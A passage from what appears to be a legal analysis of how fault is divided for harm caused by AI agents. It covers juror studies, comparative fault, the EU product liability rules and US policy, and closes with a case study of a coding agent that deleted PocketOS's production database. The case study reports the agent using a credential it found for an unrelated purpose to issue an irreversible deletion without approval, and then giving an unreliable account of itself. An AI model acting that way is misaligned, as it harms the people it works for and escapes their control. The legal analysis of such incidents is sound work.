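It is also uncertain how many people exploit the leniency on purpose. The students in Zurich plainly did, but the participants in the puzzle experiment did not delegate significantly more to the algorithm than to a person, even though the algorithm would have protected them better. They made only one such decision, whereas people who use agents every day have more chances to learn what they can get away with.

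The order of the questions could matter to a jury. If jurors first hear how little the user specified, they may start from the sympathy that Brown received. A judge could instead ask them to decide what the user knew and wanted before considering how vague the instruction was.

### Blaming something that cannot pay

Jurors who follow their instincts may put much of the blame on the AI system, which the law can't make liable. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 US residents about harms in medicine and war, and repeated the study with 244 more. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' desire to punish averaged 1.42 for automated systems and 2.41 for humans who had done the same thing. Yet most did not believe the punishment would deter the systems or give them what they deserved. They also opposed letting the systems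 own assets.

*Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* describes how the European Parliament raised the idea of giving AI systems legal status as "electronic persons" in 2017, then said in 2020 that there was no need to give them legal personality. One objection was that whoever is liable needs assets to pay with. Another objection, from *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, is that the threat of a penalty can only influence someone who is aware of their own existence and has preferences.

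In Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, most of the blame stayed on the AI even when its developer was mentioned, so the conflict can't be resolved by supposing that people blame the AI only because nobody has mentioned its maker. After the vague request, people gave the developer 82.2 and still gave the AI 68.5. Carro and Lagnado take the developer's high ratings as evidence against the fear that autonomous systems will leave no human responsible. That is reasonable, but a jury that has to divide 100% of the fault cannot give everyone a high rating, and the claimant may not receive the money for any share that jurors mentally assign to the software. The judge should tell jurors to divide the whole loss among people and organisations.

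People can also blame users too harshly. Under the law of negligence, a user who asked for nothing and had no reason to expect a crime would owe nothing, yet the Brown in that position got 49.4. But Lima and colleagues found that when a system was fully autonomous, people held its supervisor less responsible, and its manufacturer and the others behind it more responsible. The law would usually shift responsibility the same way, but for a different reason. A court would ask what the supervisor could have prevented, so it would make little allowance for autonomy that resulted from the supervisor switching off the confirmation prompts.

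## Setting the shares

A jury that finds the user, the firm and the developer all at fault must still decide how much of the loss each should bear. No legal formula converts findings about authority, control, causation and knowledge into percentages. Judges tell jurors what to weigh, the jurors choose the percentages, and other rules then determine who pays whom.

### From findings to payments

Under comparative fault, the court gives each party a percentage of the responsibility and reduces the claimant's damages by the claimant's own percentage. The American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts* lists two things to weigh: the nature of each person's risky conduct, including what they knew and intended, and how strongly that conduct is connected to the harm. English judges weigh blame and causation in much the same way.

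Experienced judges can disagree widely about the shares. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl in Scotland stepped out from behind a school minibus, and a car going too fast for the conditions hit her. The trial judge held her 90% responsible, the appeal court 70% and the UK Supreme Court 50%, by three votes to two. An expert who puts a user's share at exactly 37% is therefore claiming more precision than courts achieve for a road accident.

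A small difference in shares can still decide whether a claimant recovers anything. Suppose the firm in the backup example sues the developer for $100,000. If the jury puts 45% of the fault on the firm, it recovers $55,000. At 55%, it recovers $45,000 in California or New York but nothing in most US states, which bar a claimant whose share passes a threshold of about half. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, generally bar a claimant who was at fault at all. If the user was an employee doing their job, the firm is normally responsible for the user's share as well as its own.

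Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman's fiancé rammed her car on a Disney racing ride. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney, and Disney had to pay 86% of her damages. A defendant who pays more than its share can usually claim contribution from the others, but will recover little if they have no money. Many states, including Florida, have since limited the rule, so a defendant often owes only its own share, and the claimant bears the loss if another defendant can't pay.

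Whether liability is joint matters for AI agents because the person most at fault may be anonymous. Suppose Scott Shambaugh sued the developers of OpenClaw, and the jury put 80% of the fault on MJ Rathbun's unknown operator and 20% on the developers. He could collect all of his damages from the developers under joint liability, but only a fifth without it.

A contract can shift the loss after the jury has divided it. Suppose the jury puts 60% of the firm's $100,000 loss on the harness company, but the company's terms cap its liability at one year's fees, $2,400. If the cap is valid, the firm receives $2,400 instead of $60,000. Caps do not bind people who never agreed to them, so a customer whose records were in the backup could try to sue the harness company for the full amount. But the terms may also include an indemnity, which requires the firm to repay the company for such claims and so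 returns the loss to the firm. English law lets a court strike down an unreasonable cap in a business's standard terms. US courts enforce caps between businesses more readily, and they often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the firm's rights come mainly from the contract.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Under strict product liability, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. US courts usually ask a claimant who challenges a product's design to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The large differences between harnesses in tests would help the claimant show this, but US courts disagree on when software counts as a product.

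The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), settles that point for Europe by listing software among products. Its Recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes, and a chart in Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) includes software used over the internet. If a defective model makes the whole agent defective, both the model's developer and the harness company that built the model in can be liable. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which could protect the volunteers behind a tool like OpenClaw.

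The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products. If a developer updates an agent every week, people will argue about which version did the harm and when that version reached the market.

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court presumes a defect if any of these is true:

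- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. For agents, the first presumption may matter most because it works much like the adverse inference that Yao recommends when a developer's log is missing.

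The directive gives the user's wording a small role. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court has to consider its "reasonably foreseeable use". Short, loose instructions are among the most foreseeable uses of an agent. If the defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone they are responsible for, can reduce it. A user who writes "free up space" and loses family photographs may therefore recover less. If the same instruction destroys a neighbour's photographs, the neighbour's claim against the manufacturer is not reduced, but the manufacturer can then try to recover part of the payment under national law. The manufacturer also cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes the injured person.

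These rules would still have helped almost nobody in the cases above. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data "not used for professional purposes". The firm that lost its customer records has no claim, and neither does Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent at most cost him money. Shambaugh would need a diagnosed psychological injury, because damage to reputation is not on the list. The lawsuits over companion chatbots and self-harm fit the rules much more closely.

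National law matters too, because a directive binds governments, and a claimant generally cannot enforce it against a company until the country has passed its own statute. A survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found in about August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs and twelve other countries had drafts. It found no public progress in Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg or Malta. Hausding (2026) reports in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that Germany's parliament then voted on 8 October, and the governing coalition announced in a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that the law had passed. Nicolas (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that German consumers will be able to claim for lost data. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's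 government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

Countries are not supposed to make the rules stricter or looser except where the directive allows it. Reed Smith says Finland and Sweden have still proposed softer wording for "excessive difficulties", which would make the presumptions easier to trigger. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

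The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that, in an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted it back, while the centre-right argued that Europe already had enough rules. The centre-right's main example was the AI Act, which regulates how companies build and sell AI but does not set out how a court should divide a loss, so the gap remains for a business whose agent deletes its data.

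### The White House's preference for lawsuits

As of October 2026, the US government had no comparable statute and did not want one. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argued that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents promptly and repair the harm.

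It is unclear under Bessent's principle whether the creator is the model's developer, the harness company or a deployer that wrote half of the agent's standing instructions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has said that responsibility should follow the instruction, which would often put it on the user. Both men belong to the same administration, but a court could not apply both views in the backup example.

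Lawsuits have one advantage over detailed rules: a judge can look at the actual harness, login and instruction. But they come after the harm and may take years, and contractual caps can remove most of the financial threat that is supposed to keep developers careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He is right to worry about criminal law, but a negligence claim does not depend on intent.

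Two proposals in Congress would change the law. The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking keeps a form of fault for developers. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so a victim would no longer need to prove what the developer knew or how its tests had gone. But the developer would probably ask for a reduction because of the user's wording, and unless the statute settled whether to allow one, the parties would still argue over shares.

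### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could pay the victim before blame is divided. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, suggests copying the UK's arrangement for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, perhaps the manufacturer. The shares still have to be settled, but the dispute is between companies that have the money to wait for the logs.

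An insurer could also charge less for an agent that asks before it deletes anything, which would give the deployer a reason to care about the harness before an accident. The 2018 Act has a sensible rule for careless users, under which the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was not appropriate. Someone who gave an untested agent full rights over the only copy of their own data would be in a similar position.

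Cars are easier to insure than agents, though. Each car has a registration plate and a keeper, whereas anyone can run an agent on a laptop under a false name, and MJ Rathbun's operator would probably not have bought a policy. Most car crashes are also independent of one another, but a developer's bad update could cause thousands of policyholders to lose data on the same afternoon, and an insurer that had based its premiums on ordinary accidents might be unable to pay. Compulsory cover makes most sense for businesses that deploy agents on other people's data, because they are easy to identify and the victims have no say in how the agents work.

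### A scale that follows autonomy

Interface's main proposal is a scale of five levels, from agents with narrow tasks and close supervision to agents that decide and act almost alone. As autonomy rises and the user loses control, liability moves from the user to the developer. The brief is inconsistent about where the move happens:

| Level | Executive summary | Body of the brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Largely the user | The user |
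| 3 | Starting to move to developers | The user |
| 4 | Starting to move to developers | Moving away from the user |
| 5 | Developers bear more | Moving away from the user |

For an agent at level 3, the summary and the body could lead to different results on the same facts. Many coding agents are near that level, since they work alone for long stretches but can stop for approval.

The idea behind the scale is reasonable. It is unfair to blame someone for a choice they had no chance to make, and a developer that carries more liability at level 5 has a reason to sell a level 4 product with approval steps. Interface acknowledges that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly because they expect to be "off the hook", so it wants them to keep a duty to choose and supervise agents with care. It also admits that nobody has a good way to measure autonomy. British law requires the government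 to authorise a self-driving car before it goes on the road, but nobody authorises agents, so users cannot rely on an official check.

The moral hazard is worse than the brief suggests. It defines an agent's autonomy partly by the ability to work from "high-level, underspecified goals". A user who types "free up space" instead of naming a folder is giving the agent more autonomy, and so is a user who switches off the confirmation prompts. If a court judged the level of autonomy by how the agent ran that day, both users could reduce their liability by being less careful. Judging it by the product as sold would avoid this, but would ignore any changes the deployer made to the settings.

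The scale has only two sides, and it puts everyone who shapes the agent's functions on the developer's side. That helps a victim who wants one defendant, but it doesn't help divide the loss between a model company and a harness company. It also has no obvious place for a cloud provider whose interface carried out the deletion. A court could use the level as background when deciding what care to expect from each party, but the harmful step and the settings behind it are better evidence.

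### Dividing a risk between wording and harness

Reruns of an agent can show how much risk each party added, and people may want to turn those figures into shares of blame. In this invented example, an expert finds the following rates of harm.

| | Careful harness | Permissive harness |
|---|---|---|
| Careful wording | 1% | 5% |
| Loose wording | 4% | 20% |

Together, the loose wording and the permissive harness add 19 percentage points to the 1% that remains when everyone is careful. But how much of that comes from the wording depends on which change the expert makes first:

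| Order | Added by wording | Added by harness |
|---|---|---|
| Wording first, then harness | 3 points (1% to 4%) | 16 points (4% to 20%) |
| Harness first, then wording | 15 points (5% to 20%) | 4 points (1% to 5%) |
| Average | 9 points | 10 points |

The last row is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of people who cooperate. It averages what each person adds over every possible order in which they could join. The shares always sum to the total, and two factors with identical effects get equal shares. These properties make the method attractive to an expert who has to defend a number in court.

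Most of each share in the nearly equal result comes from a joint effect. Loose wording alone adds 3 points, and the permissive harness alone adds 4. The other 12 points, nearly two-thirds of the added risk, appear only when both are present, and the method gives half of them to each. The arithmetic is sound, but the rates don't show who should answer for those 12 points.

A court might have a good reason to prefer one order over the average, because the average treats different cases alike. Users write short instructions all day, so a court could expect a developer to build for loose wording. If loose wording is the starting point, the risk starts at 4% and the permissive harness adds the other 16 points. The opposite order suits a case where a firm's technicians chose the permissive harness and knew how it behaved. They should have worded their requests with that harness in mind, and their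 loose wording raised the risk from 5% to 20%.

The shares also change with the number of factors. Suppose the permissive harness consists of two settings, no confirmation prompt and unlimited delete rights, and neither has any effect without the other. Averaging over the six possible orders of the three changes now gives the wording 7 points, down from 9, and each setting 6, which raises the harness's total from 10 to 12. Yet the agent behaves exactly as before. Chockler and Halpern's scores have a similar weakness.

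Causation gives another pair of figures. Of the cases where harm happened with both factors present, careful wording would have prevented at least 75%, since the rate would have been 5% instead of 20%. A careful harness would have prevented at least 80%. Both figures meet the usual test of more likely than not, so the user and whoever chose the harness can each be liable for the whole loss before anyone considers shares.

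A court can turn a share of risk into a share of fault only after asking whether each party should have acted differently. A manager whose IT supplier wrongly assured her about the backups may owe nothing for her 9 points, while one who typed the same vague request but wanted the records gone deserves far more than 9/19 of the blame. The effort a precaution takes also matters. A developer can protect every customer by adding one prompt, while each customer must remember to write carefully every time. The calculation is most useful as a check on exaggeration, for example when a developer claims that the wording explains nearly everything.

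### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

The loss of PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026 is a good test because two of the parties published their own accounts. Crane, the founder, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day, while his company was still in trouble. Abdelwahab gave the cloud provider's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Each has an interest in the outcome. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported that neither Anthropic, which developed the model, nor Cursor, which made the harness, had issued a public statement.

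Crane describes the instruction as a routine task in staging, the test copy of the system, but does not quote it. He says that nobody asked for a deletion, and Abdelwahab agrees. On these accounts, the instruction determined very little of the act. The agent started looking for a fix when a credential did not match, so a useful rerun would have to reproduce that error as well as the instruction's wording.

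Crane had also told the agent, in standing project rules, never to guess. After the event, the agent quoted another standing rule, against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent did not use it to delete the database, so a program that enforced the rule word for word would have allowed the command. But a sensible person would see that the rule's purpose covered the deletion too.

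Crane calls the agent's text a written confession. *Empty Pockets*, a critical commentary in The Daily WTF, rightly rejects that label, since an agent's account of itself is less reliable than a log. The text is decent evidence that the rules were in the agent's context, because Crane checked them against his own files and Cursor's published wording, but it is poor evidence that the agent guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

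The agent found a token (a long password for programs) in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a command deleting a volume (a storage disk). The search for the token was a warning sign, but the harmful step was the command. Under Yao's sorting rule, this is probably collaborative planning with a missing confirmation, because the agent was still trying, however badly, to get past the credential error and finish its task, and it crossed a high-risk boundary without asking anyone.

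**Authority.** Fixing a credential problem might include requesting a new credential, but no reasonable assistant would think it included deleting a disk. The token did not give permission either, since PocketOS had created it to manage web domains. Crane's case is weaker against Railway, though. Railway received a properly authenticated command and, according to Abdelwahab, treated it exactly as it would have treated one from an automated script. Because PocketOS had created the token, Railway can argue that the request appeared to come from its customer.

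**Control.** The deletion took nine seconds, so only the powers that each party had beforehand matter:

| Party | What it could have done | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Keep the token where the agent could not read it | No deletion |
| PocketOS | Keep recent backups with another provider | Deletion, but a fast recovery |
| Cursor | Hold destructive commands for approval | No deletion, if the user said no |
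| Railway | Let a domain token manage only domains | No deletion |
| Railway | Allow time to undo deletions | Deletion, but a fast recovery |
| Anthropic | Train the model not to use credentials it happens to find | Fewer such deletions |

PocketOS was both user and deployer. The AI Incident Database is right to list it as the deployer, because PocketOS connected the agent to its own code. The Daily WTF implies that PocketOS had switched off Cursor's approvals, but it infers this from documentation about actions through third-party connections, whereas this agent sent its command directly from a terminal. The most important unpublished fact in the case may be whether terminal commands needed approval, and who had set that.

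**Causation.** Each row in the table except the last describes something that would probably have prevented all or most of the loss, so PocketOS, Cursor and Railway could each be a but-for cause. Railway's missing undo stands out because its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to reverse the same deletion. An undo would also have helped whether the mistake came from an agent, a script or a tired engineer. Railway extended the delay to its programming interface within days. Under US evidence rules, a claimant can't use a later repair to prove fault, but may use it to show that the repair was feasible if Railway denies that.

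The case against Anthropic is weakest on causation. A better-trained model might have stopped at the credential error, but nobody has published reruns showing how often this model looks for tokens or how other models respond to the same error.

**Knowledge.** Crane says PocketOS did not know that a token made for domains could delete a disk, and would never have stored the token if it had known. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Narrower tokens might not have helped, because The Daily WTF tried the process and found that even the narrowest kind could do anything within one environment. A token that could change production domains could therefore also delete production disks. Crane adds that Railway's customers had been asking for finer limits for years, which, if true, means Railway knew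 about the weakness.

PocketOS also knew some of the relevant facts. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Crane quotes the line himself, though he calls it buried. PocketOS's last independent backup was three months old. Any engineer would know that leaving a live token in a project file is risky, whatever the token's exact permissions.

Crane's evidence against Cursor is that one of its employees admitted a "critical bug" in a safety mode in December 2025, after an agent ignored an instruction to run nothing. This supports a finding that Cursor knew its safeguards could fail. The Daily WTF points out that the same evidence can also be used against PocketOS, which chose the product. Crane's list does not show how much of this he knew before April. Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone wanted the deletion, so the dispute is only about whether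 the parties took enough care.

### Defensible divisions for PocketOS

On the published facts, a reasonable starting point is 40% for Railway, 35% for PocketOS, 20% for Cursor and 5% for Anthropic. These shares are a judgement. Railway gets the largest share because it omitted an easy protection that it already offered elsewhere, and because its tokens carried powers that customers would not expect. PocketOS made two ordinary mistakes, one with the token and one with the backups. Cursor gets less because it is unclear whether its harness failed or its customer had relaxed it.

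Someone could fairly put PocketOS first even without new facts. The Daily WTF argues that cloud providers' programming interfaces generally carry out authenticated commands without further questions, and that customers have to protect their keys. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* leans the other way and reads Railway's post as an admission of some culpability. Other evidence could move the division much further:

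| If the evidence showed that ... | PocketOS | Railway | Cursor | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the published accounts | 35% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| PocketOS turned off approval for terminal commands despite a clear warning | 50% | 35% | 10% | 5% |
| PocketOS knew the token could delete disks | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Approval was on, and Cursor's harness failed to ask | 25% | 35% | 35% | 5% |
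| Railway had seen similar losses and postponed the undo | 25% | 55% | 15% | 5% |
| Anthropic's tests had shown the habit, and it did not warn Cursor | 30% | 35% | 15% | 20% |

The range for PocketOS is therefore about 25% to 55%, and for Railway 30% to 55%. The instruction hardly affects any row. If Crane published it and it read "fix whatever is blocking you, do not ask me", PocketOS's share should rise, because those words would have discouraged the agent from asking the one question that could have prevented the loss.

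If PocketOS lost $100,000 (an invented figure) and bore 35% of the blame, it could recover $65,000 from the other three, subject to any liability cap in their terms. If it bore 55%, it would recover nothing in most US states. A car rental business that lost a day's bookings was not at fault, so comparative fault would not reduce its claim, though it would face the usual obstacles to recovering a purely financial loss. In California, no defendant could avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, because AB 316 bars that defence. The EU directive would not have helped PocketOS or the rental businesses, even if it had been in force, because the data was used for professional purposes.

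The loss also has two parts that may deserve different shares of blame. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on a Friday, within ten minutes. According to The Deep Dive, the chief executive stepped in on Sunday evening and restored the data within an hour from Railway's separate disaster backups. Abdelwahab says all of it came back. The Deep Dive mentions a remaining three-month gap, but that probably describes the old backup PocketOS had used in the meantime.

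If Railway could have done on Friday what it did on Sunday, much of the weekend's disruption came from the delay. PocketOS's stray token would still be a cause of the disruption, but Railway alone controlled when recovery started. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen, which may excuse some of the delay. Railway's internal messages should show when its staff realised that the disaster backups were intact, and a court could hold Railway responsible for most of the cost after that point.
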